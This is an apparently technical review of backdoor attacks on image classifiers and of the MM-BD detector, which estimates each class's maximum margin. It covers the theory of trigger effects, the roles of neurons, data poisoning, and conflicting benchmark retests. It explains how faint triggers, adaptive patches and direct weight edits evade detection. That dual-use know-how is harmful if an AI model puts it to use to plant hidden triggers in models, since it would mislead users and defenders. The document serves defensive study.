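The trigger alone therefore contributes a difference of at least $2\tau$ between the target and source logits.

Suppose that $\tau = 4$, and that a clean source image has a source logit of 9 and a target logit of 3. The target logit trails by 6, and the trigger must put it at least 4 ahead, so the trigger must increase the target logit minus the source logit by at least 10. It could raise the target logit by 10, or raise it by 6 and lower the source logit by 4. The required 10 exceeds the general minimum of $2\tau = 8$ because this clean image has a margin of 6, which is 2 more than the assumed minimum of $\tau$.

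Wang and colleagues conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least $2\tau$, whereas legitimate training images guarantee only $\tau$ for each class. This is their mathematical reason to expect an unusually high maximum margin for the target class.

### What the bound leaves open

A higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher maximum. With $\tau = 4$, the lower bound is 8 for the target class and 4 for the others, but an easily recognized class could still reach 30 on its own.

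By the same algebra, replacing a clean stop sign with a clean speed-limit sign also changes the difference between the two classes' logits by at least $2\tau$, so a change of this size isn't unique to backdoors. The trigger is unusual in how little of the picture it has to change. One of the triggers in the experiments alters a single pixel, while a natural change of class may alter almost every pixel.

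A small trigger can also be added to an image that already belongs to the target class. In the linear model, a real speed-limit sign scores at least $\tau$ higher for "speed limit" than for "stop", so an additive trigger raises that lead to at least $3\tau$ if the sum stays within the permitted pixel range. This is arguably a better reason than the $2\tau$ bound to expect an unusual maximum, because natural and planted evidence can add up in a single input. It still gives no upper limit for the other classes.

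Both results hold only for classes that the attacker used as sources. If a third class in the numerical example has a logit of 1 on the clean image, the target class already leads it by 2, so the trigger needs to add only 2 more for the poisoned image to reach the required margin of 4. The maximum margin is computed by subtracting the largest of all the other logits, so a large lead over one source class may not be enough to make the maximum margin unusual.

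The type of attack also matters. A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so its contribution varies from image to image and includes the loss of whatever it covers. The $2\tau$ bound then applies to each replacement separately, not to one fixed pattern. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already belong to the target class, so the second inequality doesn't follow from fitting the training set. A speed-limit sign could reach the required margin without the trigger. Attackers therefore first damage the natural features with adversarial perturbations, so that the network has to rely on the trigger.

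Real networks aren't linear, but part of the argument still holds. If the source class leads by at least $\tau$ before the trigger is added and the target class leads by at least $\tau$ afterward, the difference between their scores has changed by at least $2\tau$ in any classifier. Linearity is needed only to conclude that the trigger would contribute just as much on any other input. In a deep network, a sticker might add 10 points on a stop sign and almost nothing on random noise.

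Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, extend the argument to nonlinear networks for small additive triggers. They approximate the effect of the trigger by the slope of the logit difference at the clean image:

$$v\cdot\nabla(g_t-g_s)(x_s) \gtrsim 2\tau.$$

A faint trigger thus requires a steep slope. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the chessboard trigger moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of only about 0.46. If $2\tau$ is 8, the logit difference must rise by at least 17 points per unit of distance in that direction. A bright patch changes the image too much for the slope at the clean image to predict the rise reliably.

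Benign networks also have steep slopes, which adversarial examples exploit. In a backdoored network, however, the same direction must be steep for nearly all source images. Wang, Miller and Kesidis link the size of the effect to the ReLU function, which many networks apply to their internal activations. ReLU replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it sets no upper limit on them.

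### A test in two dimensions

Since the bound doesn't determine the maximum, Wang and colleagues also looked at maxima directly in an example small enough to plot. The inputs had two coordinates and fell into three classes. Each class had 500 training points, drawn from a mixture of many normal distributions to imitate the variety of natural features. The researchers created two poisoned versions of the training set, one with 10 backdoor points and one with 100, both with class 3 as the target.

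They trained a network with three hidden layers on each version. Both networks had a clean accuracy of nearly 91%. The attack success rate was 92% with 10 backdoor points and 99% with 100.

Wang and colleagues plotted each class's margin over the whole input plane. In both networks, the peak for class 3 was far higher than those for the other two classes, and the contrast was stronger with 100 backdoor points. The backdoor points made up only 0.7% of the smaller poisoned training set and 6% of the larger one.

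The most persuasive part of the experiment is that the contrast between class 3 and the other classes grew with the number of backdoor points. The plots show only poisoned networks, so class 3 might have had a somewhat higher peak even without the attack, but that can't explain why the contrast grew when only the poisoning changed.

The example also differs from a photograph, where a trigger can change pixels that matter little for the natural classes. With two coordinates, any shift moves the point through the space that separates the classes. The experiment shows that a few poisoned points can produce a high peak, but not how often this happens in image networks, which the detection experiments address.

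### Which part of the network supplies the extra score

In the earlier formula for a linear head, the target class's lead consists of a clean term, a trigger term and the difference between the biases. The clean term usually favors the true class, so the other two must more than compensate for the attack to succeed. Yu and colleagues write the target's share of the trigger term as

$$w_t\cdot\delta = \|w_t\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\varphi,$$

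where the double bars denote the length of a vector and $\varphi$ is the angle between the target's weights and the feature shift $\delta$. Citing earlier work, Yu and colleagues note that $\delta$ tends to be nearly perpendicular to clean features. The target weights initially point toward clean features, so $\cos\varphi$ starts near 0 and the trigger has little effect.

Training can increase the trigger's effect on the target logit in several ways. Suppose that $w_t$ has length 2, $\delta$ has length 10 and $\cos\varphi$ is 0.1, so the trigger adds 2 to the target logit. To make the trigger add 10, training could turn the head's target weights toward $\delta$ until $\cos\varphi$ reaches 0.5, or change the backbone so that $\delta$ has length 50. It could also make the target weights five times as long, but unless their direction changed too, this would multiply the target's response to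 clean features by five, which could ruin clean accuracy.

A higher target bias also helps, but only up to a point, because it raises the target logit on every input. In the earlier example, the source logit was 9 and the target logit was 3, with a required margin of 4. Raising the target bias by 2 reduces the source's lead on the clean image from 6 to 4, so the trigger needs to add 8 instead of 10. Raising the bias further would leave the clean image with less than the required margin, so the trigger must still add at least $2\tau$.

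Different attacks, datasets and architectures can produce different combinations of these changes. Yu and colleagues use this to explain why detectors that inspect one statistic of the weights give inconsistent results. A backdoored model may have ordinary weights and an ordinary bias for the target class if the backbone produces a large enough feature shift.

### Neurons that separate clean and triggered inputs

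The feature shift originates in the backbone. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) looked for the neurons responsible. In the convolutional networks they studied, a neuron is one channel of a layer, and each channel applies the same filter across the whole image. They measured the loss for the true labels on triggered images, then removed one neuron and measured the loss again. If the loss fell by more than a chosen threshold, they called the removed neuron a backdoor neuron.

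Zheng and colleagues then recorded each neuron's largest response, before the nonlinearity, to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without the trigger in a backdoored ResNet-18. The two sets of responses had almost identical distributions in a typical benign neuron but formed two separate groups in a typical backdoor neuron. They model these two groups as a mixture of two normal distributions.

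A defender can detect this separation without triggered images, because the batch-normalization layers of a backdoored model store statistics computed from both clean and poisoned training images. Suppose a neuron's clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its triggered values have the same spread around a mean of 5. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is 1.8. The defender can find the mismatch by running clean images through the model and comparing their statistics with the stored ones.

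Removing a neuron is a stronger test than observing its response to the trigger, because removal shows that the neuron contributes to the misclassification. The two-group pattern has weaker support, since Zheng and colleagues state it as an assumption based on observation and their plots show selected neurons. A backdoor could also be spread across so many neurons that no single one separates the groups.

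The chessboard trigger seems to come close to this case. Wang and colleagues estimated how high each neuron's activation must be to preserve the network's outputs on clean images, then did the same for triggered images. For a BadNets patch, some neurons in the first convolutional layer needed much higher activations on triggered images. For the chessboard, the two sets of values were much closer. They suggest that the faint pattern changes many neurons' activations slightly, and that these small changes add up to a large logit difference. If so, an attack can have a large effect on the target score without any single neuron standing out. Capping the activations, a repair discussed later, further tests this account.

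*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the learned shortcut as a region of latent feature space that the head assigns to the target class. The original trigger shifts an image's features toward that region, but other patterns can shift them the same way because the backbone compresses many different images into similar features. On this account, training creates a direction in feature space that raises the target score, rather than making the network memorize the trigger's exact pixels.

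### Why a nonlinear network learns the trigger more easily

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how much a network gains from being able to learn a feature for the trigger. They used a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes with normally distributed inputs, and the attacker shifts a share $\pi$ of the source class by a fixed trigger and relabels it. As the source class makes up half the data, the poisoning rate is $\pi/2$. The score is

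$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c,$$

and its sign determines the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term can act as a trigger detector, because it responds more and more strongly to inputs that lie far out in the direction $u$.

Without poisoning, training sets the detector's weight $\beta$ to 0, so the detector doesn't affect the score. Poisoning makes $\beta$ nonzero, with the sign that favors the target class. Let $r$ be the size of the trigger relative to the natural variation within a class. If the poisoning rate $\pi$ is small and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi r^2$. The detector squares its response to the trigger, which adds another factor of $r^2$, so its contribution to the score grows as $\pi r^4$. In a purely linear classifier, the trigger's contribution grows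 only as $\pi r^2$.

Doubling the trigger's size therefore multiplies its effect by about 16 in the model with the detector, compared with 4 in the linear model, until the detector saturates. An attacker who wants the same success rate with one hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger 10 times as large against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as large against the model with the detector. Clean accuracy stays almost the same in both cases, because the change that poisoning causes in it is proportional to $\pi^2$.

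In one comparison based on handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of the source class gave an attack success rate of 97% with the detector and 15% without it. However, in their main tests, Seddik and Seddik replaced the real images with normally distributed samples that had the same mean and covariance. They also chose the direction $u$ that responds most strongly to the trigger instead of learning it. When they trained $u$ by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger, so their choice is optimistic but has some support from the training results.

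This model supports the claim that poisoning creates a trigger detector, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the resulting margins. It uses squared loss with target scores of +1 and −1, which penalizes scores that overshoot those values, whereas cross-entropy never does. Still, the detector's squared term is one way a network could produce extreme scores outside the training data, because an input with twice the trained shift would get four times the contribution from the detector.

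Seddik and Seddik write that triggers work more easily in directions where the data naturally vary a lot, which conflicts with Flynn and colleagues. But their formula effectively divides the trigger's length by the standard deviation of the data in its direction. A trigger of length 1 has an effective size of 2 where the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 where it is 2. Under the formula, then, triggers work more easily where the data vary little, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues, so the error appears to be in the wording.

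### A stronger training trigger can have a weaker effect

It would be natural to assume that a more conspicuous trigger in the training data leads the network to give it more weight. In the linear classifiers that Flynn and colleagues studied, this is true only up to a point. With squared loss, the learned weight in the trigger's direction is approximately

$$\frac{c_1 r}{c_2+c_3r^2},$$

where $r$ is now the trigger's strength in the training data and the constants depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the weight penalty. If all three constants are 1, the weight is 0.40 at a strength of 0.5, rises to 0.50 at a strength of 1, and falls to 0.24 at a strength of 4.

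The $2\tau$ bound helps explain the decline. In a linear model, the trigger's contribution is its strength multiplied by the weight difference in its direction. If the contribution must be at least 8, a trigger of strength 1 needs a weight difference of 8, but a trigger of strength 4 needs only 2. Once the network separates the poisoned examples easily, increasing the weight barely reduces the loss, and the penalty on large weights pushes it toward a smaller value.

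Seddik and Seddik found that stronger triggers work better, but they increase the strength at training and test time together, while Flynn and colleagues keep the test trigger fixed, so the two results are consistent. In the example above, the effect on a training image is the weight times the training strength, which rises from 0.20 to 0.50 to 0.94. With the test strength fixed at 0.5, the effect on a test image rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.12.

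Flynn and colleagues found a similar peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in the corner and a poisoning rate of 5%. Averaged over 25 runs, the attack success rate for a fixed test trigger rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger. A faint trigger in training can force the network to give the pattern more weight, so an attacker who then uses a strong trigger at test time may gain a higher success rate as well as concealment.

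### Overfitting or ordinary learning?

Wang and colleagues use "overfitting" to mean extreme confidence in the target class caused by the repetition of one pattern. This differs from the usual meaning, which is learning peculiarities of the training set that don't carry over to new data. A successful backdoor does carry over, since the trigger works on images the network has never seen, and clean accuracy barely falls.

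Other papers describe this process differently. Seddik and Seddik note in their review of earlier theory that Manoj and Blum (2021) related backdoors to excess capacity, a network's ability to fit more than its main task requires. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argued instead that a backdoor is a strong but spurious feature. On that view, the network learns a rule that holds in its training data, where the sticker always appears with the label "speed limit", and the rule is wrong only because those labels are false.

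These accounts are partly compatible. Spare capacity could allow the model to learn the backdoor, and the trigger's consistency could explain why it does. The accounts differ more on whether the effect comes from memorizing individual poisoned images or from learning a feature those images share. In an experiment relevant to this question, Wang and colleagues trained five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can change the weights and adds random noise to the updates. The maximum margins of all classes shrank, but the target class still stood out in all five models.

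This favors a shared feature over memorization of single images, though not decisively. Clean accuracy fell to 58%, which is poor for CIFAR-10, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues used little noise because more would have sharply reduced the attack success rate. The experiment therefore can't show whether stronger limits on each example's influence would remove the high margin while leaving the backdoor intact.

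A simpler explanation is that poisoning adds images to the target class, and networks tend to be overconfident about classes with more training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by building a poisoned training set with 4,000 images in every class. The target class's maximum margin was still far outside the range of the other classes' margins, so class imbalance can't be the whole cause, at least in that model.

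The timing of learning may also differ between attacks. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked six attacks during training using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In certain phases of training, poisoned samples followed different paths from clean classes, and these paths also differed between attacks. An explanation based on a fixed patch may therefore not describe how a network learns every kind of trigger.

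If the trigger raises the target score because it is so consistent, a benign class whose images all share a nearly identical feature should also reach unusually high scores, even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such "intrinsic" backdoors exist and are hard to distinguish from planted ones.

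## The largest margin each class can reach

A defender who has only the model can't watch the trigger at work, but can look for the most extreme score each class allows. MM-BD, the detector that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, estimates the maximum margin of every class and flags the model if one class is far above the rest. For a class $c$ with logit function $g_c$, the maximum margin is

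$$r_c = \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains every permitted input. For images, that means every possible combination of pixel values, and nearly all of these combinations look like noise.

The defender can search without knowing the trigger because $\mathcal{X}$ already contains every triggered image, whether the attacker pasted a patch, blended in a pattern or warped the picture. The target class's maximum margin is therefore at least as large as the margin of the most confidently misclassified triggered image. The defender doesn't have to guess the formula used to apply the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The search doesn't require clean images either, because it can start from random pixels and follow the model's gradients. The resulting image may look nothing like the attacker's trigger, but that doesn't matter if its margin is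 high.

Suppose that each latent feature in the road-sign network can take any value from 0 to 3, and that some picture exists for every combination. In the backdoored version, the largest margin for "speed limit" is 18, at the features (0, 3, 3), where the stop-sign feature is zero and the speed-limit and sticker features are at their maximum. In the benign version, the largest margin for the same class is only 6. The largest margin for "stop" is 3.75 in both versions. A defender who has only the backdoored model can still see that 18 is far above 3.75.

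### Why MM-BD maximizes the margin instead of the logit

A simpler detector would maximize each class's logit and ignore the other classes, so it would miss the drop in their logits seen in the "deer" experiment.

Another option is to maximize the logit first and then calculate the margin at the resulting picture. Wang and colleagues tried this on a benign model for TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. When they raised the "plunger" logit, the "drumstick" logit rose almost as much, possibly because the two objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. Many classes had a look-alike, so the few without one seemed to be outliers, and a detector could easily have mistaken one of them for a target class. Maximizing the margin directly avoids this problem, because features that plungers and drumsticks share don't increase the margin.

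Yang, Miller and Kesidis compared the two statistics in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. (Miller and Kesidis also worked on MM-BD.) The study modified both detectors to suppress each class's natural features during the search. On CIFAR-10, both modified versions cleared 96% of benign models. The margin version caught 84% of the models with an input-aware attack and 76% of those with a clean-label attack, compared with 66% and 56% for the logit version. The two versions were about equal on patches and faint patterns.

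### The search

For each class, MM-BD estimates $r_c$ as follows:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate how the margin of class $c$ would change with each pixel, and move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Return any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin changes by less than 0.001% from one step to the next.
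5. Do all of this from 30 random starting images and keep the highest margin.

This procedure is called projected gradient ascent. It finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one, so the estimate can fall short of the true maximum but can't exceed it. A backdoored model may look benign if all 30 searches miss the high peak of the target class. A benign model may also look backdoored if the search happens to work better for one class than for the others. Wang and colleagues say that the number of starts and the stopping rule are not critical to accuracy.

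### From ten margins to a p-value

Logit scales differ between networks, so MM-BD compares the classes of one model with each other instead of using a fixed cutoff for the maximum margin. It sets aside the largest of the $K$ estimates, $r_{\max}$, and fits a Gamma distribution to the other $K-1$. Gamma distributions cover positive numbers and have a tail to the right. The fitted curve is the null distribution, which describes how large the maximum margins would be without a backdoor. Doubling every logit in the network would double all the margins and stretch the fitted curve by the same factor, so the result wouldn't change.

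Let $H_0(r)$ be the probability that a value from the null distribution is below $r$. If $K-1$ independent values come from this distribution, all of them are below $r_{\max}$ with probability $H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$. The p-value is the probability that at least one of them is not:

$$p = 1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

MM-BD reports a backdoor if $p$ is below 0.05, and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

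With ten classes, the exponent is 9. Suppose that $r_{\max}$ exceeds 99% of the null distribution, so $H_0(r_{\max})=0.99$. Then $p=1-0.99^9=0.086$, and the model passes as benign. If $H_0(r_{\max})=0.999$, then $p=1-0.999^9=0.009$, and MM-BD flags the model. A value that only one draw in a hundred would exceed isn't convincing by itself, because the detector picked the largest of ten classes and one of them has to be the largest. (Strictly, $r_{\max}$ is the largest of $K$ values and not of $K-1$, but an exponent of 10 would only raise 0.086 to 0.096.)

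### Fitting a curve to nine numbers

With ten classes, the verdict changes when $H_0(r_{\max})$ passes 0.9943. The detector therefore has to estimate from nine numbers where the top 0.57% of the null distribution begins, and nine numbers provide very little information about events that happen once in 175 draws. The choice of the Gamma family largely determines the shape of the tail, and another family that fits the same numbers equally well could reverse the verdict.

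If the model is benign, setting aside the largest margin also makes the null distribution too narrow. That margin comes from the same distribution as the others, so a curve fitted without it makes it look more unusual than it is.

Suppose that the maximum margins of a benign model are independent and follow an exponential distribution, and that the detector fits an exponential curve to all but the largest. With ten classes, a test at the 0.05 level would then flag about 17% of benign models instead of 5%. The rate would be about 8% with 43 classes and 6% with 200. Fitting a Gamma curve would probably raise these rates, because it has two parameters to estimate instead of one. The margins of classes in the same network aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

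The measured rates follow the same order. Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 13% of their benign models on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. They also attribute the CIFAR-10 rate to the nine numbers. On GTSRB, which has 43 classes, the rate was 10%, and they suggest uneven class sizes as the cause. That may be right, but the calculation gives 8% without any imbalance, and the measured 10% is only three models out of 30.

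A stricter threshold reduces false positives but detects somewhat fewer backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced the true positive rate from 91.3% to 82.3% and the false positive rate from 11.3% to 0. (The main results imply a false positive rate of 13.3% at the 0.05 threshold, for what seem to be the same benign models.) These rates come from one set of models, and a defender without benign models of their own couldn't check them.

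The test fails if every class is a target. In an all-to-all attack, each class is the target for images from one other class, so there are no untouched classes from which to estimate the null distribution. The margins still help distinguish backdoored models from benign ones. Wang and colleagues trained ten models with all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 and compared their maximum margins with those of ten benign models. For false positive rates below 0.25, the area under the ROC curve was 0.247 out of a possible 0.25. But to use this difference, a defender would need an outside reference for a normal margin, which the p-value was supposed to make unnecessary.

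### What Wang and colleagues found

The main experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet and MobileNet on GTSRB. A backdoored model counted as detected only if MM-BD also identified the right target class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | CIFAR-10, all other classes as sources | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (additive) | 86.7% | 90.0% | 60% | 73.3% |
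| One pixel (additive) | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random-noise patch | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-color patch | 76.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 86.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most entries are based on 30 models, but three are based on ten: the chessboard and the blended patch on CIFAR-100, and the noise patch on GTSRB. On TinyImageNet, the only attack was a noise patch, which MM-BD detected in nine of ten models.

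The weakest result, six out of ten for the chessboard on CIFAR-100, appears only in the paper's appendix. The main results for that dataset cover three other attacks. The chessboard was also the hardest trigger on GTSRB, so the result isn't a fluke of testing only ten models. In later experiments by Yang, Miller and Kesidis, MM-BD caught 10% of chessboard models on GTSRB and 28% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, but all of them on CIFAR-10.

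Attacks with a single source class were harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate averaged over the five triggers was 84.7% with one source class and 98.0% when the attacker used every class except the target as a source. This fits the linear model in the previous section, which guarantees a large trigger effect only against the source classes. MM-BD still did well compared with older detectors that assume many source classes.

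Some other attacks give the attacker more control or use triggers that differ between images. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected all ten models backdoored with WaNet and eight of ten with the input-aware attack. For a clean-label attack, detection rose with the poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Models detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 11% | 1 of 10 |
| 1.5% | 65% | 6 of 10 |
| 6% | 88% | 8 of 10 |
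| 25% | 94% | 10 of 10 |

These rates are probably shares of the target class rather than of the whole training set, since such an attack poisons only the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. The one detection in the first row is hard to interpret because an attack that succeeds 11% of the time has barely created a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on classifiers they had trained to recognize spoken commands. The backdoor trigger covered 40 of the 8,000 values in each recording. MM-BD identified all ten backdoored models and flagged none of the ten benign ones. On point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space, it identified seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten benign ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that intrinsic backdoors are responsible, because earlier work had found that one small pattern can make benign point-cloud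 classifiers assign many different objects to the same class.

MM-BD also detected the backdoor in all five models trained with differential privacy. Their margins were smaller, but scaling all the margins down does not change the p-value.

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, MM-BD's search took an average of 27 seconds per model for CIFAR-10, 37 seconds for GTSRB, just under two minutes for CIFAR-100 and a little over eight minutes for TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse took about five minutes for CIFAR-10 and three hours for TinyImageNet. MM-BD's running time grows with network size and with the number of classes, since it repeats the search for each class.

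### What others found

Later tests gave much worse results, although most came from researchers who were introducing a competing detector.

*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in Sharif University of Technology's international Rayan AI Contest. One task was to tell backdoored models from benign ones, given each model and a set of clean images 1% the size of its training set. Entries had one minute per model on an RTX 4090. Nafisi and colleagues put MM-BD's accuracy at about 60%. Their modified version reached 78%, one point behind the winning team.

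Their version searches among internal activations instead of pixels. It runs clean images through the first part of the network, then adjusts the resulting activations for 100 steps to make the network as confident as possible in one class. They enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels first, which improved accuracy. They also replaced the Gamma distribution with an exponential one and raised the p-value threshold to 0.08. They report that starting from real activations worked better than starting from random ones, but they don't say how many of the 18 points came from each change. They tried many layers and distributions before choosing, which could have tailored the method to their development models, but the final score came from models that the organizers had kept private.

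The largest retest of MM-BD covered 1,350 backdoored and 232 benign models. It was part of the 2026 benchmark that Yu and colleagues built to evaluate the head-probing detector described in the next section.

| Dataset | Backdoored / benign models | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 / 20 | 60.0% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 210 / 77 | 31.9% | 26.0% |
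| GTSRB | 840 / 91 | 40.4% | 15.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 280 / 44 | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| All | 1,350 / 232 | 35.1% | 19.4% |

On a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and benign models, a true positive rate of 35.1% and a false positive rate of 19.4% would give an accuracy of 58%. That is close to the 60% from the contest, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contest only required detecting whether a model had a backdoor, while Yu and colleagues apparently also required MM-BD to identify the right target.

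Speed was less of a problem in the benchmark, except for large networks. The average time per model was 16 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about half an hour on TinyImageNet, and a vision transformer took at least an hour and a half.

### Four tests of nearly the same case

The studies' results differ even on the case they share, a patch trigger in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The benchmark also covers many networks and attacks that Wang and colleagues didn't test, which could explain a lower average but not the difference in the shared case.

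| Test | Poisoning rate | MM-BD's result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1% | 100% detected, 13% false positives |
| Yang, Miller and Kesidis | 0.1% | 82% detected, 14% false positives |
| *ArcGen* | Varies by model | AUROC of 0.94 |
| Yu and colleagues | 10% | 25% detected, 10% false positives |

*ArcGen* (2025) compares MM-BD with a new detector that learns from example models and is meant to work on architectures it hasn't seen. The AUROC here measures how well MM-BD ranks whole models, not single inputs. MM-BD worked well in this case in three of the four tests, but in the fourth it missed three-quarters of the models.

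Wang and colleagues detected 30 of 30 models with the noise patch when all the other classes were sources, and Yu and colleagues detected 8 of 32. Chance can't explain this difference, so it must come from how the researchers trained the models, which patches they used or how they ran the detector.

### Thresholds and search effort

The threshold explains little of the gap. Yu and colleagues tuned it for each combination of dataset and architecture, using other models they knew to be backdoored or benign, rather than simply applying the 0.05 rule. A real defender would have less help than this, but the tuning also means that the 19.4% isn't the false positive rate of MM-BD as published. In the threshold test by Wang and colleagues, even a tenfold stricter cutoff left the true positive rate above 80%. The AUROC values in *ArcGen* don't depend on a threshold, and some are near 0.5, so no threshold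 would reliably separate backdoored from benign models for those networks.

The timings give no sign that Yu and colleagues weakened MM-BD by searching less thoroughly. In one of their experiments, MM-BD took an average of 28.6 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 27.2 seconds in the original tests on the same type of graphics card. They also say they used the official code.

The search might work badly on some networks even with the usual effort. If the high peak of the target class is narrow, a search that starts from random noise may never reach it. Nafisi and colleagues got better results when they started from the features of real images, which fits this explanation, but they also moved the search to another layer. A proper test would be to take the models that MM-BD missed, start the search from an image with the real trigger, and check whether it finds a much higher margin.

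### Poisoning rates and source classes

A low poisoning rate can make a backdoor hard to find, but the usual rate in the benchmark was 10%, so this can't explain the poor results there. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 1% for patches, and Yang, Miller and Kesidis still detected 82% at a rate of 0.1%.

Yu and colleagues also varied the rate directly, with eight patches on three sizes of network. Each entry is the number of backdoored models detected out of 16.

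| Network | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 of 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 11 | 9 | 19 of 20 |

The numbers rise from left to right only for ResNet-34, and for ResNet-18 they fall, so more poisoning doesn't seem to make the target class stand out more in every architecture. With 16 models per entry, some of this could be noise. The strangest result is in the last row, where MM-BD flagged almost every benign ResNet-50. Either some class in these networks naturally has a far higher maximum margin than the rest, or the tuned threshold was badly wrong for them.

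Yang, Miller and Kesidis found that detection improves with more poisoning for three attacks that MM-BD often missed at low poisoning rates. In the benchmark, however, another factor has a larger effect than the poisoning rate.

They also give the clearest evidence of how the number of source classes affects detection. With WaNet at a poisoning rate of 5%, MM-BD detected 90% of CIFAR-10 models when all the other classes were sources and none when there was only one source class. With a patch at 0.1%, the same change reduced detection from 82% to 66%. MM-BD could therefore be less successful against an attacker who cares about only one source class, but this doesn't explain the benchmark results, because the benchmark's main attacks seem to send images from every class to the target.

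Strong natural features are another tested cause, because a class that is very easy to recognize may have a maximum margin close to the target class's even without a backdoor. Yang, Miller and Kesidis modified the search to penalize pictures whose internal features resemble those of ten clean images from the class under test. This removes much of the natural features' contribution to the margin and leaves the trigger's. For the patch with one source class, detection rose from 66% to 96%, and false positives fell from 14% to 4%. Natural features had evidently prevented the detection of many of the backdoors in those models. Nobody has reported the same test on the benchmark's models. The method also requires clean images, which MM-BD was designed to do without.

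### Architectures, patches and attacks

Architecture affects how well MM-BD works, but which architectures are difficult varies between studies. In *ArcGen*, MM-BD's AUROC for patch attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.94 for ResNet-18, 0.79 for ShuffleNetV2, 0.58 for MobileNetV2 and 0.45 for EfficientNet-B0. On ten classes from ImageNet, it was between 0.47 and 0.53 for three vision transformers, which is no better than guessing. But it was 0.88 for MobileNetV2 on the same classes, so an architecture that is difficult for MM-BD on one dataset may not be on another.

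Yu and colleagues found the same inconsistency with their eight patches. The entries are true and false positive rates.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 87.5% / 15% | 42.5% / 20% |
| VGG-16 | 18.8% / 40% | 85.0% / 15% |
| GoogleNet | 6.3% / 50% | 17.5% / 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 25.0% / 10% | 77.5% / 5% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 46.9% / 20% | 95.0% / 35% |

EfficientNet was the easiest architecture on CIFAR-10 here and the hardest in *ArcGen*, though *ArcGen* used a different size. The contest models are another example, because Nafisi and colleagues used PreActResNet-18, which is close to the network on which MM-BD first succeeded. A list of suitable architectures would therefore be unreliable unless it also specified the dataset and training method.

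The patch's appearance also matters. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected every model except the GoogleNet ones with one of the eight patches, but only four of 20 with another. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in size, color and position change the margins in different ways. Their patches differ in several respects at once, however, so this explanation remains a guess.

MM-BD misses nearly all models backdoored by some newer attacks. It detected 5 of 88 models with adaptive patches, including those that use several triggers for different groups of images. It detected 7 of 120 classifiers built on a backdoored encoder, and about 2 of 64 backdoored by DFBA, which edits the weights of a finished model without any training. The DFBA result makes sense if the high margin comes from repeated training on the trigger. Another possible explanation is that an attacker who edits weights directly chooses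 values just large enough for the attack to work. These attacks can't explain the disagreement over ordinary patches.

### Training recipes

The main untested difference is the training recipe. Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs (passes through the training set) with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001. Yu and colleagues trained theirs for 50 epochs with plain stochastic gradient descent, and otherwise followed the default settings of BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for backdoor experiments. They also used a learning rate of 0.001, but at that rate Adam often changes the weights much more than stochastic gradient descent does.

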